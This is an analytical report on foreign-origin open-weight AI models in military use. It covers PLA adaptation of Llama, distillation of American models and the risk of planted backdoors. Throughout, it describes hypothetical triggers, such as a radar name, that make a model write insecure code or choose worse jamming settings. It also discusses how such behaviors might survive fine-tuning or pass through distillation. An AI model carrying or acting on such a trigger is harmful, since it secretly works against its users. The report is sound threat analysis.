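# Foreign-origin open-weight AI models in military use and the risk of planted behaviors

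## Open-weight models and the meaning of a planted behavior

A foreign-origin open-weight model is an AI model that a company in one country trained and published and users in another country download and run on their own computers. Armed forces and their suppliers can also do this. Chinese military researchers have built on American models, and Chinese models have spread through Western commercial software. Because whoever trains a model shapes how it behaves, this practice raises the question of whether a model from a rival state could carry a hidden behavior that serves that state's intelligence services or armed forces and appears only under conditions its makers chose.

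### What a user downloads

Most of the models at issue are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. To run one, a program cuts the input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and puts the lists through many layers of multiplication and addition. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

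The model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by, and training sets their values. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, measures how badly it predicts each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Later rounds of training reward answers that follow instructions or the developer's rules. The weights store everything the model has learned, including anything someone taught it on purpose.

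The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights and sells access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights online, so anyone with enough computing power can use the model however they like, as Webster explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The training data and process usually still stay private.

Weights do nothing until a separate program loads them. On the download page for *GLM-5.3*, the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) lists a command that installs a free program called vLLM and another that fetches the weights and starts a server. The largest models need data-center chips, but smaller ones do not, and they improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection by a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer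 graphics card match the best AI systems from no more than a year earlier.

Local use means running a model's weights on one's own machines. In hosted use, the prompts (the text a user types and any attached documents) go to someone else's servers. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a Chinese model locally by downloading the weights and running them on CAISI's own cloud servers, without ever contacting Z.ai's. A firm that sends its prompts to an American cloud company offering the same weights is a hosted user of a Chinese model, though it sends nothing to China. Public discussion often confuses a model's country of origin with the location of the server it runs on.

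Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data to fit it to a task. A navy might fine-tune a general model on its maintenance manuals so that it gets the part names right. In distillation, a developer sends questions to an existing model and trains another model on the answers, so that the new model takes on some of the old one's abilities. This does not require the original model's weights. The American security agencies regard distillation as a legitimate research technique, but NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of using it on American models without permission.

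A derived model is one made from another by fine-tuning, distillation or merging (combining the weights of several models). Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 100,000 derived models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), which describes China's open-model strategy for a US congressional commission. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's select committee on China, warned that developers can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

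### Why armed forces would want downloadable weights

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) set out the general case for open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Users can host the model privately without sending data to its developer. They can adapt it to particular tasks, they pay only for computing, and the developer cannot alter or retire their copy.

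AISI had no particular user in mind, but open-weight models have clear appeal for militaries. A ship with a model on board can keep using it after losing its satellite link, and a classified network with no internet connection can host one. Staff officers can fine-tune the model on their own report formats and draft plans without those plans appearing in a company's logs. No supplier can switch the model off in a crisis, whether on its government's orders or because it objects to what the customer is doing.

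A civilian incident in July 2026 shows several of these advantages. Hugging Face was investigating a break-in to its own systems and tried to use leading American models for the analysis. Uren reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the models' safeguards interfered, because the work meant submitting real attack commands and the providers could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. The company analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, and no sensitive data left the company. A military cyber unit would face much the same choice, with data that is more secret.

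The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese, and they trail the strongest closed models by some months, though the estimated gap depends on the test. Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its general capability index, where Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, and OpenAI's own open-weight model from August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, scored 140.8. CAISI measured a wider gap, about eight months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, and roughly level with a GPT model from the previous December. For hacking skills, which matter to armed forces, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar figure in October for the newer GLM-5.3. A Western military that wants a strong model on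 its own hardware therefore has reason to consider Chinese ones.

### Three marks of a planted behavior

A planted behavior is a harmful behavior that someone deliberately trained into a model, that stays dormant until the input meets some condition, and that serves someone other than the user when it activates. The condition, called the trigger, could be a word, a date, a place name or a type of task. Security researchers usually call this a backdoor. Fedasiuk (2026) points out in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* that a model can pass the leading safety benchmarks and still contain a backdoor, because the benchmarks do not happen to include the trigger.

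Suppose a coding assistant writes secure programs for everyone until a file mentions a certain air-defense radar, and from then on leaves out the check that keeps unauthorized users from logging in. If a developer trained it to do that for an intelligence service, the behavior meets all three criteria because it is deliberate, dormant until triggered, and harmful. Training a model to answer a secret phrase with its version number also creates a deliberate, dormant behavior, but it harms nobody.

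Deliberateness is the difficult mark to test for, because it concerns what people did rather than what the model does. Testers can discover that a model's code gets worse under some condition, but they cannot tell from the code alone whether anybody intended that. Arghire (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US defense contractor than for a Chinese organization. Such a result could come from a planted behavior or from an unintended side effect of training. For instance, training for political conformity might degrade a model's work on topics it has learned to treat as hostile. The user gets the same bad code either way, but only deliberate planting implies a rival who knows the trigger and can make plans that rely on it.

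Once the weights are on a closed network, a rival that planted a behavior in the model cannot see what the model is doing or send it new orders. The trigger has to arrive through the input, either because it occurs there naturally, like the radar's name, or because the rival gets a document containing it into the input. The harm has to come through the output, when someone installs the model's code or follows its advice.

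### Four problems that are not planted behaviors

Arguments about foreign models often slide between planted behaviors and four other problems. Local use removes only one of the four.

| Problem | Military example | Does local use remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data flowing to a foreign server | A logistics officer pastes a convoy schedule into a chatbot that runs on servers in China | Yes |
| Political slant | An analyst asks for a summary of a naval incident near Taiwan and gets Beijing's version | No |
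| Weak safeguards | An assistant that sorts a headquarters' email carries out instructions that an enemy hid in a message | No |
| Bugs in the surrounding software | An intruder on a base network exploits a flaw in the program that runs the model and reads everyone's prompts | No |

Using a model hosted in China can leak data without any trigger or special training, because prompts go to a server there. Fedasiuk notes that one request to DeepSeek's hosted V3 model can carry up to 100,000 words, and that Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work. Running the weights locally prevents this leakage. But several American developers have built products that send requests to servers in China, so a buyer has to check where a product sends prompts as well as which model it contains.

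Political slant is closer to a planted behavior. Beijing requires Chinese developers to censor certain answers, so the slant is deliberate and serves someone other than the user. But it is not dormant, since anyone can see it by asking about Taiwan, and an analyst who has seen it can allow for it. Downloading the model does not remove the slant, because it is in the weights.

Anyone who finds weak safeguards can exploit them, whereas a planted behavior favors the party who knows the trigger. The strength of safeguards varies considerably between models. Fedasiuk reports that in CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used common tricks for getting around refusals, while comparable American models complied with 8 percent. GLM-5.2 did better in CAISI's later tests, in which no publicly known attack hijacked it while it worked as an agent, handling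 email and calendars by itself. Running a model locally can weaken safeguards further, because the user loses the monitoring that a hosting company might provide and anyone with access to the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

The last confusion is between the model and the software around it. To support the claim that backdoored models are already common, Fedasiuk cites a count by the security firm Protect AI, which found some 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. This is weak evidence for planted behaviors, because a model download can include ordinary program code, and in some file formats that code runs as soon as the user opens the file. Scanners can look for such code, and Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3 in Safetensors, a format that stores the weights without any runnable code. Neither precaution protects against behaviors planted in the weights. Ordinary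 software bugs can be patched, but when the military runs a model locally, it has to do the patching itself.

### Why published weights are not like published source code

People often call open-weight models "open source", which suggests a kind of assurance that the weights do not give. Source code is text that programmers can read. If someone hides an instruction to delete files on a certain date, a line in the code tests the date, and a careful reviewer may find it. Reviewers can also compile the published code and check that the result matches the distributed program.

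A reviewer who opens Alibaba's Qwen3-235B finds 235 billion numbers, called weights, and no line of code among them that tests for a date or a radar's name. A learned response to such a condition is typically spread over a great many weights, each of which also contributes to harmless behavior. Developers publish some readable code with the weights, but it specifies the order of the multiplications and doesn't show what the model has learned. Reviewers also can't rebuild the model for comparison when the training data are private.

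Anyone can copy open weights, run them and test them as often as they like, but they cannot tell from the weights how the model will respond to an input no one has tried. The House Homeland Security Committee states in its findings that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Open weights still give a military two advantages over a closed foreign model. It can examine the weights directly and be sure that the model it tested in March is the one running in June.

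### The argument in four premises

The case for treating a rival's open-weight model as a possible weapon rests on a chain of four premises.

1. A rival's model, or a model derived from it, gets into military systems.
2. The rival would plant a behavior in a model that it releases to the whole world.
3. The planted behavior would survive the receiving military's adaptation of the model, and would activate in use.
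4. The receiving military would not find it beforehand.

All four premises have to be true. If, purely for illustration, each had a 50 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, all four would be true one time in sixteen. A low probability would not be enough to dismiss the risk, because a single planted behavior could pass into many derived models and might activate in wartime. The premises also affect one another. A government deciding whether to plant a behavior will consider how likely it is to survive and how likely a foreign laboratory is to expose it, so better detection makes planting less attractive. Bans on Chinese models, by contrast, affect only the premise about entry.

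Some of the harm people fear from foreign models does not depend on anyone planting a behavior. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that wide adoption of Chinese models spreads the Communist Party's ideology and security weaknesses into foreign systems "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger." That would be a reason for caution, but it calls for different remedies, and evidence for it is not evidence that a planted behavior exists.

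## How Chinese military researchers have used American models

In the best-documented case of military researchers building on a rival's open weights, Chinese researchers used an American model. In June 2024, six researchers in Beijing described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work that they had made from one of Meta's Llama models. Most English-language coverage is based on two accounts from November of that year, the Reuters news report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* and Cheung's *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. In this case, a planted behavior could hurt the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

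### The ChatBIT paper

Military analysts collect intelligence from public material such as news reports, journals and websites. Language models could help them read it, but the available models made up too many facts for analysts to rely on them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted to solve this problem in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*.

Of the paper's six authors, Zhang Huaping, Li Chunjin and Li Yugang worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, and Wei Shunping worked at Minzu University. Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei came from separate institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. They published in a defense technology journal and credited a grant from Beijing's municipal science fund. On this evidence, ChatBIT was a joint project of academics and military researchers, and nothing in the paper's published summary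 links it to a PLA purchase.

The team fine-tuned a Llama model on about 100,000 dialogue records it had collected online. Press accounts call these "military dialogue records", which could be misread as soldiers' conversations.

Cheung cites the paper in describing low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation. Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a model. With LoRA, researchers freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. Suppose W is one of the model's grids of weights, with 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, as in a Llama model of ChatBIT's size. The adapted model uses W + BA in place of W, where B has 5,120 rows and, say, 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 5,120 columns. B and A together contain 81,920 numbers, about 0.3 percent as many as the roughly 26 million in W. The researchers train only B and A, so W keeps the values Meta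 gave it.

Accounts differ on which Llama model the team used, but the first LLaMA is much more likely than Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues name LLaMA-13B, the spelling Meta used for its first release (13B means 13 billion weights). One text of the Reuters story has "Llama 2 13B", while another that Reuters circulated has "Llama 13B". The version bylined Pomfret and Pang says Meta released "Llama 2 13B" in February 2023. That date fits only the first LLaMA, since Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) gives July 18, 2023 as the release date of Llama 2. Cheung also links the model to Llama 2, but the early-2023 launch and the trillion tokens of training text he mentions match the first LLaMA. Its weights leaked soon after release, according to Wikipedia's *Llama (language model)*, so the team could have obtained them without asking Meta.

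### How good ChatBIT was

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that American academics had made from the same LLaMA model. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order.

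None of these scores measures factual accuracy. An answer that gives the wrong range for a missile in the reference's phrasing can score higher than a correct answer worded differently. A model trained on 100,000 military dialogues will also pick up their phrasing, so it should gain a few points on overlap even if it has learned few new facts. The scores are therefore weak evidence for the ChatBIT paper's conclusion that the model gives more accurate and reliable military information.

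Cheung also relays examples from the researchers. ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. ChatBIT also explained at length a Chinese measure of how much a weapon contributes to combat power, but Vicuna's explanation was superficial. However, the researchers chose these examples themselves, and Vicuna's makers had not trained it for military questions.

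The most widely repeated figure, 90 percent, refers to another model, Vicuna, and did not measure performance relative to GPT-4. Reuters reported that ChatBIT outperformed models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4, which a hurried reader could take to mean that the PLA had a chatbot nearly as good as OpenAI's best.

The comparison with ChatGPT comes from *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS's announcement of its chatbot. LMSYS put 80 questions to five chatbots and had GPT-4 grade the answers out of ten. Vicuna scored 638 points, or 92 percent of ChatGPT's 693. The comparison was with ChatGPT as it stood in March 2023, and GPT-4 served only as the judge. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was a poor judge of answers about coding and mathematics. The claim therefore shows only that ChatBIT beat Vicuna, which cost about $300 to train, on word overlap.

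Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, raised a different objection, telling Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens that go into most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because those tokens are used in the original training, which Meta had already paid for. Fine-tuning takes far less data, and LMSYS made Vicuna with only 70,000 conversations. Her doubt about the researchers' results is still reasonable, since 100,000 records can more easily teach a model a style and a vocabulary than make an unreliable model reliable.

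The team intended ChatBIT for gathering and processing intelligence and for informing operational decisions. They planned to explore strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making later. According to Cheung, they considered it ready for military question-answering and operational support. But they did not say whether anyone had put it into service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. China's defense ministry, the institutions and the researchers did not answer Reuters' questions. Wu, Guo and Hou, who worked at the same Academy of Military Science center as Geng, were more cautious about a related technology. Their article in the same journal issue, *The impact of multi-modal large language models on open-source audio-visual information research* (2024), judged that models handling images and sound were still some way from direct use.

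### Other military work with Llama

ChatBIT was one of several such projects. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to plan how a combat aircraft should jam enemy radar. Llama set the general parameters for the jamming, and a second program, trained by trial and error, adjusted them as the opponent maneuvered. Cheung reports that the combination raised the reward score by roughly 25 to 31 percent in one simulation. The researchers define this score to represent successful jamming, so the result depends on how well their simulation resembles a real radar.

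Researchers at an institute of Norinco, a state arms manufacturer, explored using Llama 2 to control the simulated units that troops train against. Police researchers studied using Llama to summarize incident reports and sort cases, with the city of Yueqing as one example. Cheung puts the policing and radar work under a heading that calls the models "deployed", but his evidence for this work consists of studies and a simulation.

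The security firm Recorded Future reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Eyes*, a wider survey of the PLA's use of generative AI for intelligence. It judged that the foreign models in use very likely included ones from Meta, OpenAI and BigScience, an international research project, and listed DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba among the likely domestic suppliers. Much of the evidence comes from patent applications, which show what an institution has designed but may never have built.

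### Meta's license and its change of policy

Meta's licenses prohibited these military uses. The *LLaMA License Agreement*, which covered the first release, allowed only non-commercial research and ruled out "military purposes" and surveillance. The terms for later models ruled out "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Under the first agreement, a breach ends the license automatically, and disputes go to the courts of San Mateo County, California. A PLA institute is unlikely to appear in those courts, and Meta cannot disable a copy of Llama on a computer in Beijing.

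Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use was unauthorized and broke the company's policy. A Meta spokesperson added that the role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. ChatBIT's base model was indeed old, having been released more than a year before the paper appeared, but the other Llama projects show that Chinese military researchers were interested in more than a single version.

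Within days, Meta opened Llama to US defense and national security agencies and their contractors. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the change in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. He named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster, and Scale AI was fine-tuning it for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities. Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* relayed a Bloomberg report that Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would get similar access. In September 2025, the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, announced an arrangement to make Llama more accessible to every federal department (GSA, 2025).

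The timing makes the announcement look like a response to the ChatBIT story, though arrangements with 14 companies would normally take longer than a few days. Clegg's own argument was about competition. He expected the world to settle on one open standard for AI, as it had with Linux and Android, and wanted that standard to be American. Meyer (2024) interpreted the move similarly in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*.

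Meta's 2025 terms for Llama 4 still included a general ban on military uses and espionage, so the allied governments were using an exception. In practice, the terms mattered most to users who intended to follow them. American contractors needed Meta's permission before they could openly sell the Pentagon a product containing Llama, while the Chinese researchers had used Llama without permission.

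### Distillation from American models

Chinese military researchers have also used American models whose weights they could not download. In July 2026 Reuters reported, citing more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, that they had been distilling models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Jamestown Foundation supplied much of the material, and Cheung analyzed more than 60 of the papers. Reuters verified the literature and found another two dozen military-linked cases.

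Those totals cover two practices. In some projects, researchers collected answers from an American model and trained a Chinese one on them. In others, they used distillation to make a model small enough to fit on a drone or a ship, by training it to imitate a larger one. This second practice is common in engineering, and the larger model can be entirely Chinese. Of the four military-linked projects that Reuters describes in most detail, two are of each kind.

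| Researchers | Model they learned from | Purpose of the new model | American model reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Handling software code inside military networks | Yes |
| North University of China, which has close ties to the weapons industry | Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | Sorting social media posts for monitoring and moderation | Yes |
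| The PLA's National University of Defense Technology | A larger image-processing model | Analyzing live video on board a drone | No |
| Academy of Military Science | A larger target-recognition model | Recognizing targets on tactical hardware in simulated maritime operations | No |

Reuters does not say how many of the 80-odd documents involve an American model. The drone and target-recognition projects are the closest to combat. The drone project would let a drone support navigation and targeting after losing communications, and the target-recognition project ran in a simulation with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. But nothing in the report connects either project with American AI, so it does not support citing them as examples of the PLA copying OpenAI or Anthropic.

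The most revealing project came from Unit 96941, whose researchers wanted a model that could work with sensitive military source code. In a 2025 paper, they judged third-party models unsuitable for classified information. They had GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then trained a domestic model on those summaries and ran it entirely inside Chinese military networks. The domestic model could then summarize sensitive code without the code leaving those networks.

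It is unclear how sensitive the code in the first step was. Reuters writes that the unit used GPT-3.5 "to process sensitive military source code", which would mean that a PLA cyber unit sent such code to an American company. It would have made more sense to use harmless code for the summaries and save the secret code for the finished model. Even then, OpenAI could have learned something about the unit's interests from the requests, if it knew who sent them.

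Researchers at North University used Claude to generate artificial training examples for a program that classifies text. The work was more useful for censorship than for combat. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not sell access to Claude in China or to firms Beijing controls, and that it monitors for violations. It also warned that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards.

Cheung thinks reasoning is the most valuable ability to copy. By training on the steps a Western model writes out before its answer, researchers can give a small local model some of that ability, which was expensive to develop. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien, made a narrower claim, telling Reuters that distillation transfers "selected capabilities" into a cheaper system. The two projects that name an American model fit Koverko's description better, since one produced a model that summarizes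 code and the other a model that sorts posts.

### The turn to DeepSeek and Qwen

By 2025 the PLA's purchasing notices mostly referred to Chinese models. In March the *South China Morning Post* reported that the PLA was using DeepSeek in non-combat roles and exploring combat ones, according to FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025). That month a unit in Anhui Province requested a cyber range, a network for practicing attack and defense, that would work with "DeepSeek and other large models". Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* quotes that notice and describes another requesting a DeepSeek model for propaganda and "psychological attack".

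The fullest account is *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), which is based on notices from the PLA's procurement website. Cheung and Lau found dozens of notices over six months that explicitly called for tools using DeepSeek's models. The site posts about 25,000 notices a day, and they concede that few are for military AI. In a separate review in October 2025, Reuters saw a dozen tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters could not verify every tender in the Jamestown collection.

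Tenders and research papers show only what military units wanted to buy and what researchers hoped for. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours, but Reuters could not check this. Norinco has unveiled the P60, a vehicle that runs on DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometers an hour. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents existed.

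PLA researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Some praise it for running on Huawei's chips and on small platforms such as drones. Others at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy objected that DeepSeek's R1 model is far too large for small vehicles, and that the "more compact" V3 reasons less well and sometimes picks targets too aggressively. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and both have the same number of weights, so parts of this literature may be based on little hands-on experience.

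Most of the contracts went to private companies that build products around DeepSeek's models. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which sells computers with Huawei chips. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, these companies can build on them without its help, so a tender that names DeepSeek is not evidence that DeepSeek works for the PLA. But the US State Department told Reuters that DeepSeek willingly works for the PLA. DeepSeek did not respond.

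Cheung and Lau found political and practical reasons for preferring domestic models. Beijing speaks of "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on Western technology and more control over important systems. DeepSeek was also cheap, and it worked with chips that Washington could not cut off. The independence is incomplete, since Reuters found that military-linked academics cited Nvidia's A100 chip in 35 recent patent applications and Huawei's Ascend chips in 15.

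### What Chinese military writers see as the risk

Chinese military writers discuss the dangers of large models in some detail, but planted behaviors barely appear in the Reuters and Jamestown reports on their work. The clearest warning about outside models comes from Unit 96941, which judged third-party models unfit for classified material. That could include Chinese models, since a Chinese company's chatbot would also take the unit's data outside its network. The unit's researchers instead built a model on their own network, which prevents leaks but does not address behaviors in the weights. They also trained it on text from GPT-3.5, which they probably would not have done if they feared hidden influence from American AI.

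Researchers who worked with Llama complained mainly about its training data. Cheung reports that they found the data too general for military work and that it contained too little Chinese text, which left the model with biases and gaps in its knowledge of strategy. They added more data to address these shortcomings, and nothing in their complaints suggests that they thought somebody had tampered with the model.

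The concern closest to tampering is about DeepSeek, a domestic model. Some PLA analysts fear that the open-source parts of its ecosystem could lead to code exposure, data leaks and "adversarial manipulation", according to Cheung and Lau. "Adversarial manipulation" could mean that an enemy corrupts a model's training, but it could as easily mean that an enemy feeds misleading inputs to a sound model. The proposed protection combines "federated verification", watermark tracing and multifactor authentication. Watermarks help trace where a copy or an output came from, and authentication controls who can log in, but neither would expose a trigger in the weights. In January 2026, researchers at the Army Engineering University discussed a different danger, that outsiders could reconstruct a Chinese model's abilities from its public answers.

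This near-silence is weak evidence about what the PLA believes. Its security reviews would be secret, and the Western analysts who read the public papers were mostly looking for signs of adoption. Chinese officers would also have reason to be suspicious, since the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to foreign governments. Still, the public papers show that several groups of military researchers built on American models, apparently without having to explain why the models were safe.

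### The PLA as the exposed party

Neither Reuters nor Jamestown reports a planted behavior in any of the American models that Chinese researchers used. But the cases show where one could have done damage, depending on what the researchers took.

If ChatBIT's developers used LoRA to adapt Meta's weights, the model still contains all the original weights and anything hidden in them, though the added weights might stop a hidden behavior from activating. The AVIC project would have been an even better target for a planted behavior. Suppose an American agency had arranged for Llama 2 to choose slightly worse jamming settings whenever the input described a certain American radar. Any realistic scenario would contain the trigger without anyone having to insert it, and the worse settings would look plausible. The engineers would probably have noticed only if their simulation included that radar and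 modeled it accurately.

Meta released the first LLaMA for academic research in February 2023, more than a year before the ChatBIT paper, and could hardly have known which Chinese institutes would use it or for what. An agency trying to plant a behavior in the model could have prepared for broad subjects, such as American radars or Taiwan, but not for a particular PLA system.

Unit 96941 and North University had only the outputs of GPT-3.5 and Claude, not the weights, so a planted behavior could have reached their models only through the text they trained on. Experiments on whether a hidden trait can pass from one model to another this way bear on the question of what survives adaptation. While the researchers were still sending requests, an American company that recognized them could also have given them worse answers, and stopped whenever it liked, which is simpler than planting a trigger.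 This risk of hosted use ended for Unit 96941 once it had finished the summaries and was running its own model.

These cases support the premise that foreign models can enter military use, but they have no bearing on whether anyone plants behaviors in those models. Chinese military researchers used American models because they were good and easy to get, even though the license forbade it and relations between China and the United States were poor. Western engineers face the same temptation now that the best open-weight models are Chinese. However, most of the evidence that foreign models enter military use still comes from laboratories, and no public source shows an American model in a PLA system that forces depend on.

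The PLA may remain exposed to American models even if it buys Chinese ones. American agencies have accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models without authorization. If the agencies are right about those two, some of the models that the PLA prefers for sovereignty were trained partly on the outputs of American models. China rejects the accusations, and Moonshot has denied that it built its Kimi K3 that way.

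## How a rival's model enters a military system, and when it still counts as foreign

A rival's model, or something made from it, can get into military systems by five routes. Staff can type questions into a chatbot that the rival's company hosts. A unit or contractor can run the rival's weights on its own machines. A supplier can sell a product that contains a fine-tuned version. A developer can distill the rival's model into a different one. A programmer can use the rival's model to write code for military software without anyone installing the model there. Each route is further from the original weights than the one before, and the origin generally becomes harder to see.

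### Hosted chatbots and local copies

A rival's company that hosts a chatbot can read the prompts, see which account or network they come from, and tamper with the answers, so the rival doesn't need a planted behavior to exploit the chatbot. Users can usually tell that the chatbot is foreign, and the network's logs record the connection. The foreign origin is less obvious behind an American product, such as the internal coding assistant in Fedasiuk's example, which sends pieces of a startup's code to DeepSeek with every request.

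A unit that runs the weights locally receives any planted behavior intact. The unit can confirm where the file came from by computing a checksum, a short code derived from the file's contents, and comparing it with the developer's. A staff officer who later uses the model through an in-house chat window may not know which model it is.

Many people download a repackaged copy of a model instead of the original. Volunteers shrink popular models to fit ordinary computers and upload the results. Such copies are so common that *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open models, excludes them when counting derived models. Anyone who repackages a model can tamper with it. Fedasiuk describes a 2025 finding by the firm Pillar Security that attackers could hide malicious instructions in a type of model file with 1.5 million copies in circulation.

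### Products built on Chinese weights

The best-documented Western product of this kind is Composer 2, a programming model that the American company Anysphere released in March 2026 for its coding tool, Cursor. Anysphere did not mention at launch that it had built the model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. It confirmed this only after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

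The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names the base model and explains the choice. The team compared candidates on programming knowledge, ability to track changing values, accuracy in predicting Cursor's own code, and efficiency. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has just over a trillion weights, and trained it further on a large body of text that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many programming tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the successor, Composer 2.5, also starts from Kimi K2.5.

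It is hard to say how much of Kimi remains in the finished product. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to build Composer 2. A hidden behavior, however, need not fade in proportion to the computing used for later training. Cursor's reinforcement learning adjusted all the weights, which could disrupt such a behavior. But training mostly changes the responses that its examples elicit, so training on ordinary coding tasks might not change the response to a trigger that never appears in them.

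Other companies have been more open from the start. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, describes two announcements from the legal sector. Thomson Reuters built its Thomson-1 model for document-review work that it had previously given to Anthropic's Claude. Thomson-1 is based on Snowdon, an earlier Thomson Reuters system built from Alibaba's Qwen. Harvey, a legal software firm whose investors include OpenAI, trained its Tenet model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K3.

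A buyer who knows only the name Thomson-1 can trace it back through Snowdon to Qwen only because Thomson Reuters published the chain. On Hugging Face, people who upload a derived model can name its parent in a tag, and Lambert and Brand use these tags to count derived models. A product used through a website or an app carries no such tag, so a military buyer has to ask the supplier and trust the answer.

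### Models distilled from a rival's outputs

In distillation, only the rival model's text reaches the new model. The new model can pick up anything that shows in that text, including factual errors, political slant and careless coding habits. A planted behavior is harder to copy this way because it stays dormant until triggered. If the rival model writes insecure code only when a file mentions a certain radar, its answers won't contain the planted flaw unless the developer's questions happen to mention that radar.

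Subliminal learning is a possible exception. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes favors cats too, although the training data never mentions them. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), this happens most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model, but traits can pass between different models when the questions cover a broad range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources and that ChatBIT's developers may have used. A general fondness for cats is also much simpler than a harmful response that appears only after a trigger.

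The origin of a distilled model is difficult to establish from the file alone. Its weights need not resemble those of the teacher, the model whose outputs it was trained on, so an inspector can't rely on comparing the two. The developer's account is usually the best evidence, but a company that distilled without permission has a motive to hide it.

### DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B

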